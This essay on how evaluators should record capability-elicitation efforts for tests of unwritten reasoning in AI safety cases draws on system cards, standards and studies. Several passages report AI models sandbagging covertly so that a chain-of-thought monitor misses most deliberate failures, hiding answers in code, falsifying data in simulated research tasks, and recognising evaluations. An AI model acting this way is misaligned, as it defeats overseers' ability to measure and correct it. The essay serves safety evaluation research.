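In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had given the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, competition maths problems and required an immediate answer, so the model couldn't write its reasoning down. Astra's time horizon (the length of problem it solves half the time) was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

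Anyone arguing from the second figure that Sol can't solve ten-minute problems without writing would need to know how UK AISI arrived at it. Solved examples, or a count to 300 after each problem, might have raised the score, and it isn't clear from the card's summary of the test whether UK AISI tried either.

### What a record needs to include

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It tells evaluators to keep "clear records of which settings were tried, which were discarded" and why they chose the final setup. Records of the discarded settings are especially useful after a failed test because they show which easy improvements the testers have already ruled out.

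A record should start with the exact model version, since a provider may serve a compressed copy that performs worse than the original. It should also include whether safeguards were on, because a refusal can look like inability. In a 60-question test of laboratory know-how relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted Astra's 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, above the baseline. Astra would probably have scored between these two figures if it had tried to answer every question, since it might have got some of those 16 wrong.

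For a no-CoT test, evaluators also have to record how they prevented written reasoning. They might have turned the model's reasoning off, written the start of its reply, or thrown out any answer that contained reasoning. OpenAI used a setting called "reasoning=None", which it has no plans to offer to customers, so most outsiders can't rerun its tests in the same way.

A model will also usually score lower if it gets one attempt per question than if it gets twenty and needs only one correct answer. The International Network advises evaluators to choose statistics that fit their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. When evaluators argue that a model lacks a capability, the worst case is the highest score that any permitted setup produced.

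If evaluators fine-tuned the model, they should record what data they used and whether they kept the test questions out of it. The International Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% kept unseen for the final score. With 400 questions, the final set would contain 80 to 120. Evaluators should also record the size of this set, because a model that failed all 80 questions could still have a true success rate of almost 4% (at 95% confidence).

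Staff time alone is not very informative, but it helps show whether the score had stopped improving when the work ended. Suppose each day of work adds half as much as the day before. If the last day added one percentage point, all future days together would add only one more. If it added ten, the testers stopped far too early. But gains don't always shrink so smoothly, and a plateau is evidence only about methods similar to those already tried. Balesni and colleagues had tried to train models to represent the bridge entity, without success, before Shi found a version of the method that worked.

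Finally, the record should list the positive controls. METR (2024) suggests running the whole procedure on a reference model to check that the score is reasonable, and possibly on a password-locked model too. For a no-CoT test, a good reference would be a model that can already chain facts without writing out its reasoning. If that model also fails, the test is probably at fault.

### Two invented records with the same score

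Suppose two teams test the same model on two-hop questions without CoT. Both report a best score of 7%, when always giving the most common answer would score 5%, and both conclude that the model can't chain two facts. Their records might look like this:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Public version, release unknown | Named release, with and without safeguards |
| Prompts | One, without solved examples | 24, including solved examples, repeated questions and filler |
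| Scaffold | No information | None; the team rejected replies that contained reasoning |
| Sampling | One answer per question | 20 answers per question, plus the probability of the right answer |
| Fine-tuning | None | 600 other two-hop questions with immediate answers |
| Staff time | Half a day | 15 days |
| Best score | 7%, from a single run | 5% on day 2, 7% on day 6, 7% on day 15 |
| Positive controls | None | 96% on the single facts; 91% with CoT; 58% for a reference model without CoT |

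Team A's model may not have known the facts, or may have misunderstood the format. Team B has ruled out both problems, and its reference model shows that the test can be passed. A reader might estimate that a model with the ability would still fail Team A's test 70% of the time and Team B's 20% of the time. If the reader initially thought it 50% likely that the ability was absent, Team A's result would raise that probability to 59%, and Team B's would raise it to 83%.

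Readers have to estimate the miss rates themselves, since no record can supply them. A more sceptical reader might give Team B a miss rate of 0.4, which would lower the probability to 71%. But with a detailed record, the two readers can at least argue about specifics, such as whether 600 training questions were enough.

Team B's record still omits how the model learned the facts, which was the obstacle in several of the earlier experiments. If Team B had taught the model invented facts in a single wording, the team's miss rate for facts learned in ordinary pretraining would be much higher than 0.2.

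### What the written standards require

The standard with the most legal weight is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must use at least "state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize under-elicitation and model deception". Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolding, tools, and changes to how much computation the model can use while answering.

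The Code also requires elicitation to match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. UK AISI similarly uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of skill and money. This works well for misuse, where testers can ask what a skilled criminal would try. It is harder to apply to scheming, because further training or a long prompt might bring out the ability by accident, without any outsider trying to.

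The European Commission calls the Code a "voluntary tool", and according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Meta declined to sign it. But the AI Act is binding, and a provider that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission will start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

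METR's guidelines have no legal force, but they are more specific about when testers may stop. Testers first work on a development set of tasks, where they fix every spurious failure and look for the main causes of the rest. They can stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure, or the five biggest causes if new types keep appearing. They then run the final test, explain each failure, and state that as far as they know no simple change would greatly raise the score. METR also recommends that another team later check this statement by trying to beat the score. It describes its recommendations as informed guesses that it hasn't yet tested in experiments.

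METR wrote the guidelines mainly for agents, and one part could mislead no-CoT testers. It lists "difficulty with mental math or logic when this is unavoidable" as a real failure. Testers should try to fix real failures during development, but they don't have to fix any that remain in the final test. Almost every failure in a no-CoT test could count as real under this description, although some disappear when the prompt repeats the question. Testers would need to try simple remedies like this before classifying a failure as real.

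UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes a checklist the institute developed for its own teams. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might improve performance. They also report negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These results would be just as valuable to outside readers of a safety case, who otherwise can't tell whether a method failed or was never tried.

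UK AISI's list of prompting techniques and METR's minimum scaffold both include CoT, so neither standard can apply unchanged to a no-CoT test.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) grades how clearly developers describe their chemical and biological tests in public reports. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing otherwise. Developers can use STREAM as a voluntary checklist. A report could earn full marks for openly describing weak elicitation. That description would still help readers, who could then give a failed test little weight.

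### What the GPT-6 Astra card discloses

OpenAI says that for its main capability tests it "tested a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It calls the results a lower bound because more prompting, fine-tuning or different scaffolding could bring out more. A lower bound can't show that a model lacks an ability, yet OpenAI concludes that it need not treat Astra as reaching its "Critical" level in biology, because Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for that level. Counting refusals as successes guards against one source of error in such a conclusion, but it doesn't limit how much more capability better elicitation might reveal.

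In the card's passage on unwritten reasoning, OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with its reasoning turned off, including tasks where it must immediately answer with a number. OpenAI considers this a concern for monitoring, because the model could carry out more complex misbehaviour without putting it into words. The passage includes no individual tasks, scores or prompts.

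Three organisations contributed evidence relevant to scheming or monitoring:

| | No-CoT reasoning tested? | Details in the card | Not in the card's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Reasoning turned off; some tasks needed an immediate number | Task names, scores, prompts |
| UK AISI | Yes, on maths problems | Type of problem, time horizons, short testing period, possible contamination | Prompts, solved examples, filler, number of days |
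| Apollo Research | No; it tested deception and sabotage | Three days of testing, six environments, reasoning effort, numbers of runs | How Apollo developed its prompts |

The missing details matter more for Sol's horizon than for Astra's. Astra's 30.9 minutes is evidence of an ability even if a better prompt would have raised it. The main threat to that result is spurious success, and UK AISI warns that contamination (Astra having seen some of the problems in training) may have inflated the figure. Whether Sol's 3.6 minutes is evidence of a limitation depends entirely on the elicitation.

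*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by a separate group, puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and one hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The group emphasises that the estimate is rough, because Astra does too well on the longer tasks in their benchmark. The estimate is good evidence of a large improvement over Sol, even if UK AISI's exact figure is too high.

Greenblatt found that repeating the problem multiplied earlier models' horizons by about 1.3. If the same factor applied to Sol and UK AISI had used a plain prompt, Sol's horizon would rise only to about 4.7 minutes. That increase would explain little of the gap between the models. A safety argument based on Sol's result would still fail for Astra, however carefully evaluators had tested Sol.

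UK AISI's maths test measures only part of out-of-context reasoning. The prompt contains each problem's premises, so a good score doesn't show that the model can recall facts from training and combine them. The other three tests measured how well Astra can control its written reasoning, how readable that reasoning is, and how often users receive a summary of it, and none of them was an n-hop test.

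### An inability claim about hidden reasoning

OpenAI also argues that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. To test this, it asked Astra to solve maths problems during a programming job and conceal the numeric answers in its code. The problems normally take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw all its output and actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that if harmful reasoning is complex enough to normally require a chain of thought, Astra is unlikely to be able to do it without OpenAI's misalignment monitors noticing.

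The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a control is useful. Sol almost completely failed some of the maths problems during the programming job, although it could usually solve them on their own. Its failure to produce a hidden answer is therefore weak evidence about its ability to hide reasoning, because it may simply have been bad at doing two jobs at once. Astra solved the problems in both settings, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

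But the monitor in this test was told to look for irrelevant maths. OpenAI's everyday monitors must watch for many kinds of misbehaviour without being told which one to look for, and Astra might evade them more easily. OpenAI's account also describes no attempt to fine-tune Astra to hide its reasoning, so the test is better evidence about Astra as released than about what further training might produce.

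The card also reports evidence that a common check for sandbagging, having a monitor read the model's chain of thought, can be unreliable. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

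Astra did this on instruction, so the result doesn't show that it would sandbag on its own. But it does mean that a tester who writes "we read the reasoning and found no plan to fail" has recorded very little about a model like Astra. A record of fine-tuning on correct answers would be more useful, and fine-tuning also works in a no-CoT test, where there is no reasoning to read.

Apollo Research disclosed the limits of its testing unusually clearly. It had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against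 Astra's alignment. Without the details about time and evaluation awareness, a reader could have taken 17 in 10,000 as strong reassurance.

### When one model's record has to support another's

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on an assessment of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and that it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

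Comparisons like this save testing time, but the case for the newer model then depends partly on the older model's elicitation record. They also require the right measure of capability, because two models of similar general ability can differ greatly at unwritten reasoning. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than twice as many competition maths problems as GPT-5.1, released the same month, when both had to answer immediately. To carry over a claim that the older model can't do some kind of unwritten reasoning, a developer would need to compare the older and newer models on no-CoT tests with the same elicitation.

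### Published audits of disclosure

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. A detailed list of elicitation conditions was among the weaker items in all three. The reports predate STREAM, so the developers had not committed to following it. The audit covers only chemistry and biology, where developers have more reason to withhold details than they would with trivia questions.

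In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' disclosures with the EU Code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the institute noted that Anthropic had reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. These details help a reader judge whether the model ran out of time or failed by chance, but they don't show which prompts Anthropic tried and abandoned.

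Both audits predate the reports on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and neither scores tests done without chain of thought. Auditors could extend STREAM with criteria for reporting how testers enforced an immediate answer, whether they tried filler, and where the model had learned the facts.

### Reasons for limited disclosure

Security is the strongest reason for leaving details out. A full account of a biology test might help someone make a weapon, and a list of successful jailbreaks would help people get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI shortened and redacted its example of Astra evading a monitor. Publishing test questions also makes future models likely to train on them, so the International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private where possible.

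These reasons justify withholding much less information about a no-CoT test. A prompt that asks where someone's spouse was born is harmless, and a developer can publish the prompt format without releasing the questions. Knowing that the testers tried 24 prompts, or that the score stopped rising on the sixth day, doesn't help an attacker either.

Commercial secrecy covers different details, such as fine-tuning data and internal scaffolds, which may reveal how a company builds its products. An outside tester with deep access could leak them. Supporting outside testers also takes time from staff who are preparing a release. In these cases, a developer can give the full record to an assessor in confidence. METR (2025) adapts the Code into a framework that lists record keeping and public documentation as separate duties, so a developer could keep a complete record and publish only part of it.

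The Code takes a similar approach to outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators follow strict confidentiality rules in return for adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activity, the probabilities behind its answers, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could use those probabilities to repeat the comparison with shuffled answers from the two-hop experiments.

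Assessors need enough time to make use of their access. Team B's invented programme took 15 days, five times as long as Apollo had with Astra. UK AISI says that limited testing time restricted the depth of its analysis, and it couldn't complete its agent-based tests of how well people can monitor Astra. Developers could give assessors more time by letting them continue after release, when there is no launch date to meet. Assessors could then try to beat the developer's published score, a check that METR recommends.

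## What the cases have in common and which inference a safety case can defend

The table compares nine cases in which researchers returned to a failed test of out-of-context reasoning or a related ability. They found an ability that the test had missed in some cases and saw the failure again in others.

| Case | First failure | Elicitation then tried | Result | What the failure turned out to show |
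|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 acting on the description of an invented chatbot | At most 6% | Paraphrased descriptions, then demonstrations as well | 17%, then 37% | An unelicited ability |
| Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reasoning from altered real facts | About 30% | A loss term based on how the model already represents the bridge entity | 62–71% | An unelicited ability |
| Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions | 46% | Filler after the question | 60% | A partly elicited ability |
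| GPT-3 reversing "A is B" | 0.1% for names | Paraphrases, other settings, prompt tuning; later, in other models, reversed training text | No gain; 100% on made-up names with reversed text | A limit confined to facts learned in one order |
| Llama 3 8B combining two invented facts | Chance | Changes to layers and loss; later, one real fact in place of an invented one | Chance; about 20% with a real fact | A limit confined to pairs of facts learned in fine-tuning |
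| GPT-4o on two-hop questions about real facts | 7.6% on average | Separate scores for each kind of bridge entity | 84.5% for countries | A limit confined to some kinds of fact |
| Small GPT-2 models combining facts about a person's friend | About 1% | Combined statements about other people in pretraining | At most 2% | A limit confined to people without such statements |
| Several models on four-hop questions | Near chance | Filler | Near chance | Possibly no ability |
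| Gemini 2.5 Pro breaking rules without getting caught | Poor | No retest of the same model; a later version had parallel thinking and more training | The later version matched humans | Not settled |

The measurements have mostly held up. For example, no one has yet shown that Llama 3 8B can combine two invented facts taught in separate documents. But most of these failures applied only to facts of one kind, or to facts taught in one way, and researchers sometimes mistakenly described them as failures of reasoning in general. Only the four-hop result still looks like a missing ability, and filler is the only remedy listed in its row.

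The table can't be used to estimate how often a failed test is wrong, because researchers are more likely to return to a failure that looks suspicious, and more likely to publish if the second attempt succeeds. It is better for seeing where improvements come from. More training on the same kind of data rarely helped. GPT-3 did worse after five passes through the repeated chatbot descriptions than after one, and a reversal dataset of 40,000 documents did no better than a small one. Scores rose when researchers changed a part of the setup that the earlier attempts had all kept the same, such as the wording of the facts, their order, where the model had learned them, or the text after the question.

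### Several failures with one cause

The same point has a mathematical form. When a model fails several tests, the rule for a single failure still applies, but the miss rate becomes the probability that a model with the ability would fail all of them. For two tests,

P(fails both | ability present) = *m* × *k*

where *m* is the miss rate of one test and *k* is the probability that a model with the ability fails the other test too, given that it failed the first.

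Suppose the prior odds are even, a model without the ability always fails, and a model with the ability fails the first test with probability *m* = 0.5. If the causes of failure are independent, the probability *k* that it also fails the second test is 0.5. The product *mk* is then 0.25, so after two failures the odds of absence are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If one elicitation defect causes both failures, *k* is 1, *mk* is 0.5, and the probability of absence is 67%, the same as after one test.

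Most real tests fall in between. In the middle column below, half of each test's miss rate comes from a defect that all the tests share, and the other half comes from chance, independently for each test.

| Failed tests | Independent causes | Half the miss rate shared | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 80% | 67% |

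The middle column never rises above 80%, however many tests the model fails. A tester who has run one test can reach 80% by adding one more with unrelated weaknesses, but needs about four more if the tests share half their miss rate. Different methods therefore add more than repeated attempts with one method.

Two methods that look different can share a defect. Balesni and colleagues' attempts, for example, all taught both facts through fine-tuning. Before adding a test, it helps to ask what single fault would make it fail together with the tests already run. If that fault is that the model learned the facts badly, another prompt won't help, but questions about facts from pretraining might.

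A method the model can't use also adds very little. Filler did not help GPT-4, so a failure with filler would hardly have changed the odds, even though filler is unlike the other methods.

### Four claims a developer could make

A failed test can support claims of very different strength. From the least demanding to the most demanding, they are:

1. Testers did not recover the ability with the methods and effort they describe. This needs only an honest, detailed record.
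2. The failure agrees with independent evidence. This needs a measurement that the same elicitation defect couldn't have spoiled, and that would probably have come out differently if the model had the ability.
3. The deployed model will have no better means of bringing out the ability than the testers had. This needs limits on the prompts, memory, tools and further training that the model will get, and new tests when any of these change.
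4. The ability is absent. This needs every permitted setup to fail, including setups that nobody has invented.

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues claimed that LLMs lacked a general ability for latent multi-hop reasoning, and a year later they withdrew the claim. The narrower claim that their methods hadn't recovered the ability would still be true. But a safety case needs a stronger claim, because a record of what testers did doesn't show what will happen after release.

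A safety case doesn't need to show that the ability is absent, because any harm would have to happen in a particular deployment, with particular inputs and tools. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accordingly defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how well particular models will score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. An ability that nothing in the deployment can bring out doesn't affect that bound.

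A developer should therefore try to defend the claim about deployment, using the test record and independent evidence as support. That claim is also the one that goes out of date. A *Redwood Research* post recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed ones, and rerunning the evaluations as scaffolds and post-training methods improve. Engineers in other industries already work in a similar way. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning.

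A developer making a no-CoT claim could name the events that would require a new test, such as further training, memory that persists between sessions, a new architecture, or any published method that raises no-CoT scores on a comparable model. The last matters because filler started to work on newer models long before anyone noticed.

### Opaque serial depth as independent evidence

Most evidence about unwritten reasoning comes from models' behaviour, and poor elicitation can distort all such evidence. The design of the network also provides evidence, because it limits how much a model can compute whatever the prompt. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this limit by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between one interpretable step and the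 next. In an ordinary LLM, the interpretable steps are the tokens it reads and writes.

To calculate the depth, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations that each take at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so the depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent operations. Adding four numbers takes two steps (add two pairs, then add the two sums), and adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n*. Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, the second takes 4 and the output takes 3, for a depth of 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they get depths from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

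These figures are upper bounds. A more efficient circuit might do the same computation in fewer steps, but the model can't do anything that requires more steps than the bound. Behavioural tests give lower bounds, because a score shows the least that a model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that takes seconds to calculate the depth. Its figures are about 28% higher than their hand calculations, an error on the cautious side.

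Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out more exact rules for what counts as interpretable. For a standard transformer, their version of the measure is roughly

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the network's internal state and *S* is the number of tokens in its context, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 1,024 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 4,500. Doubling the context with filler adds only 60 steps, or 1.3%. Better prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave the depth almost unchanged, so this bound avoids the defects that made so many behavioural tests misleading. A developer can also calculate it before training starts.

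The bound is far too loose to confirm most failures. If each hop took one layer, a 60-layer model would have room for 60 hops, but the best results so far are around three hops. We would expect a depth of 4,500 whether or not the model can chain two facts, so that figure isn't evidence either way. The bound also provides no evidence about a model that has memorised a complete strategy and only needs to retrieve it.

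Depth is more informative about long planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve some planning problems that longer serial computation solves efficiently. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in a single pass. Both failed tests and limited depth can therefore support an argument that a model can't work out a long, original plan without writing it down. But nobody has measured how many steps such a plan would take, so the argument isn't yet quantitative.

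The measure is most useful as a warning that old results no longer apply. In some proposed designs, a model reasons by passing its internal state back to itself, with no words in between. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth by about a thousand. If a model can store its internal states in a lasting memory, process them further and store them again, its depth has no fixed bound. Among open-weight models that reason in CoT, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, but they show that even fairly small models with the new designs could far exceed that.

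Someone still has to decide which steps are interpretable, and that decision can greatly change the calculated depth. DiffusionGemma is a model that drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the information passed between rounds counts as opaque, and 1.1 times if it counts as interpretable. To make the depth calculable before training, Sheffield and colleagues' rules count CoT as interpretable even if later training turns it into gibberish, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

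GPT-6 Astra shows how little depth alone explains. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. UK AISI measured Astra's no-CoT time horizon on maths problems at more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra depth may have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. This is one reason Sheffield and colleagues present depth as a complement to no-CoT tests, not a replacement.

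The two kinds of evidence, the architectural limit and the failed tests, may also stop being independent when developers change the architecture, because one change could weaken both. Models that pass their internal state back to themselves would have much greater depth, which would remove the architectural limit. Redwood Research warns that their capabilities might also be harder to elicit, which would make failed tests harder to trust. Such a model might learn over long periods by updating its internal state, and developers can't easily elicit that skill by training because training on very long sequences often fails to converge.

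### Where doubts about elicitation enter a structured argument

A safety case has to turn all this into an argument that a reviewer can check. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) presents one that covers cyber attacks. It starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down until each part rests on evidence. At each stage, it lists side claims that also have to be true and "defeaters" that could prove the argument wrong.

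In the main example, the developer argues that the system can't help a person with some technical skill but no security training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Because nobody can test this directly, the developer uses hacking puzzles as proxy tasks and sets a pass mark based on what a junior security worker could do. The system scores below the mark.

A side claim here is that the testers did not under-elicit the system. Goemans and colleagues divide it into the claims that there was no "prosaic" under-elicitation, meaning that the testers did at least as well as the attacker foreseeably could, and that the model was not sandbagging. A further side claim, which the template leaves as an assumption without evidence, is that prosaic under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only important sources of under-elicitation.

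The cases of out-of-context reasoning fit this structure with one surprise:

| What the template claims | Doubt in a cyber test | Doubt in a no-CoT test |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy tasks reflect the real ability | Puzzles may differ from attacks on real systems | Trivia may differ from strategy, and invented facts from familiar ones |
| The evaluation had no serious errors | A faulty scoring script | Undetected written reasoning |
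| There was no prosaic under-elicitation | An attacker may have better training data | Nobody repeated the question or added filler |
| The model was not sandbagging | It may fail hacking tests on purpose | It may do the same, with no written reasoning to inspect |
| There are no other important sources | Left as an assumption | The model may have learned the facts in a form it can't use |

Llama 3 8B wasn't sandbagging when it failed to combine two invented facts, and its testers had used the best methods known in 2024. A reviewer who checked only the two claims about under-elicitation would have approved the test. The test's flaw was in the invented facts, so it falls under either the proxy tasks or the unsupported assumption. Reviewers of a no-CoT safety case should therefore examine how the model learned the facts when they assess the tasks, before they look at the elicitation.

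Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters for the elicitation claims. People who find better elicitation methods may keep them secret. A well-funded attacker may have data that the testers lack. Fine-tuning may fail because the demonstrations don't suit the model. A sudden jump in ability might let a scheming model resist the fine-tuning. They recommend a conservative pass mark to guard against some of these, so that a modest improvement in score wouldn't amount to a dangerous ability.

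The template treats each claim as either true or false, which its designers acknowledge as a limitation. Doubts about individual claims add up. If the five claims in the table were independent and each 90% likely to be true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true. The designers suggest that future safety cases give each claim a probability and carry it through the argument. This would at least show readers which doubt matters most.

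### Why an attacker's budget doesn't limit scheming

Under the template, testers studying misuse can stop once their elicitation matches what the people who might misuse the model could do. In the main example, that is a person with some technical skill, up to $1,000 and several weeks. Testers would have to try much harder to match a well-resourced state, which might spend from $10 million to $1 billion over several years.

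*Redwood Research* calls this human-bounding elicitation and gives an example that makes the comparison look manageable. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing, and is probably more skilled. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can read about it too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are more sceptical of current practice but agree that evaluations could in principle work for misuse, because testers need to consider only the abilities that people can bring out.

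With scheming, the model itself or something in its ordinary work brings out the ability, without an attacker writing the prompts. Redwood Research uses a separate term, generalization-bounding elicitation, for estimating how dangerous a model could become when deployment inputs "unlock" behaviour that didn't appear in tests. Comparing salaries, budgets or weeks of effort doesn't help with this estimate, because scheming has no counterpart to the hacker with $1,000. A test that meets the cyber template could therefore leave the main question about scheming unanswered.

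A better comparison is between the number of different contexts in testing and in deployment. Suppose a model carries out some piece of unwritten reasoning in one context out of a million. A test with 10,000 different contexts has about a 1% chance of including such a context, while a deployment with 100 million would include about a hundred. Testers can't make up the difference by running the same prompt more often, because that adds no new contexts.

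Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a misaligned system might be far better at using its abilities than testers are at eliciting them. This worry is serious for an agent that can experiment with tools and write itself notes, but less convincing for out-of-context reasoning. A human attacker can read papers on elicitation, compare prompts and fine-tune a copy of the model. The model itself would have to work out how to improve its unwritten reasoning, and if it couldn't do that without writing, its attempt would appear in the text that monitors read. It also couldn't easily fix facts that it had stored badly during training.

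Deployment could still supply the missing paraphrases by accident. An agent that summarises its own logs restates the same facts in many different ways. If the developer later trains the model on those summaries, it gets the kind of paraphrased data that raised GPT-3's result from 6% to 17%. A developer who claims that deployment offers no better means of eliciting an ability therefore has to consider the next round of training data as well as users' prompts.

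The EU Code's requirement that elicitation match that of potential misusers is a form of attacker's budget. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the Code's safety chapter, defines elicitation more broadly, as enhancing a model so that testers can measure the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained". It also requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, for which the broad definition is the better standard because it doesn't depend on who brings out the ability.

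Testers could follow Redwood Research's suggestion and build a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the deployed model could plausibly be. For unwritten reasoning, they would fine-tune a copy of the model to answer hard questions immediately, then test it with familiar facts, repeated questions and filler. If the stand-in fails, the deployed model could succeed only with an advantage that the testers hadn't given the copy.

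### Whether testers can ever do enough

Barnett and Thiergart's main objection applies to every claim that a model can't do something. Evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do, and no principled method can show that testers have reached the best possible elicitation. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might always turn a failure into a success. Critics can therefore respond to any failed test by asking for more elicitation.

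Past results support the concern that a model may fail a test because of weak elicitation rather than a missing ability. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software weaknesses, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type. With the scaffold from the later Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

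Checking the elicitation has the same problem. Redwood Research points out that a capable model might also sandbag a stress test like those done with password-locked models, and ruling this out would take more elicitation.

One reply is to make a weaker claim. A participant in the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguishes strict guarantees, which would hold against any future elicitation technique, from probabilistic predictions, and considers only the predictions achievable. Testers would estimate a range for the model's ability and agree in advance to treat the model differently if the top of the range crossed a threshold. Suppose they measure a no-CoT time horizon of four minutes and are 95% confident that better elicitation would leave it under 12 minutes. They can then defend a safety argument that requires a horizon under 15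 minutes, but not one that requires a horizon under ten.

Another reply is that gains level off, but this shows only that one family of methods is unlikely to add much more. Goemans and colleagues adopt a stopping rule much like METR's, in which testers continue until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. Prompting results give this rule some support. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20 percentage points when its question appeared five times, and by only one more point when testers added solved examples. In tests of the reversal curse, however, scores stayed at zero through dozens of attempts, and then a change in the training text brought other models to 100%.

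A comment on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests a way to estimate how much capability testers have failed to elicit. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models hard on some kinds of task, so performance on those tasks is probably close to the best the model can do. Testers could conservatively assume that the model would do as well on other tasks with better elicitation. No such reference level is available for no-CoT tests yet, but a developer could produce one by training a copy of the model on a wide range of no-CoT tasks.

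The objection is right that no finite series of failures can prove an ability is missing, and a safety case that claims such proof overstates its evidence. But the same objection applies to any negative conclusion drawn from experiments, and the calculation for several tests shows when it should worry a developer. Suppose each test has a 0.5 chance of missing an ability that is present (the miss rate), the causes of failure are independent and the prior odds are even. Four failures then raise the probability of absence to 94%, and seven raise it to 99%. If half of the miss rate comes from a defect shared by all the tests, the probability never passes 80%, however many tests of the same kind are added.

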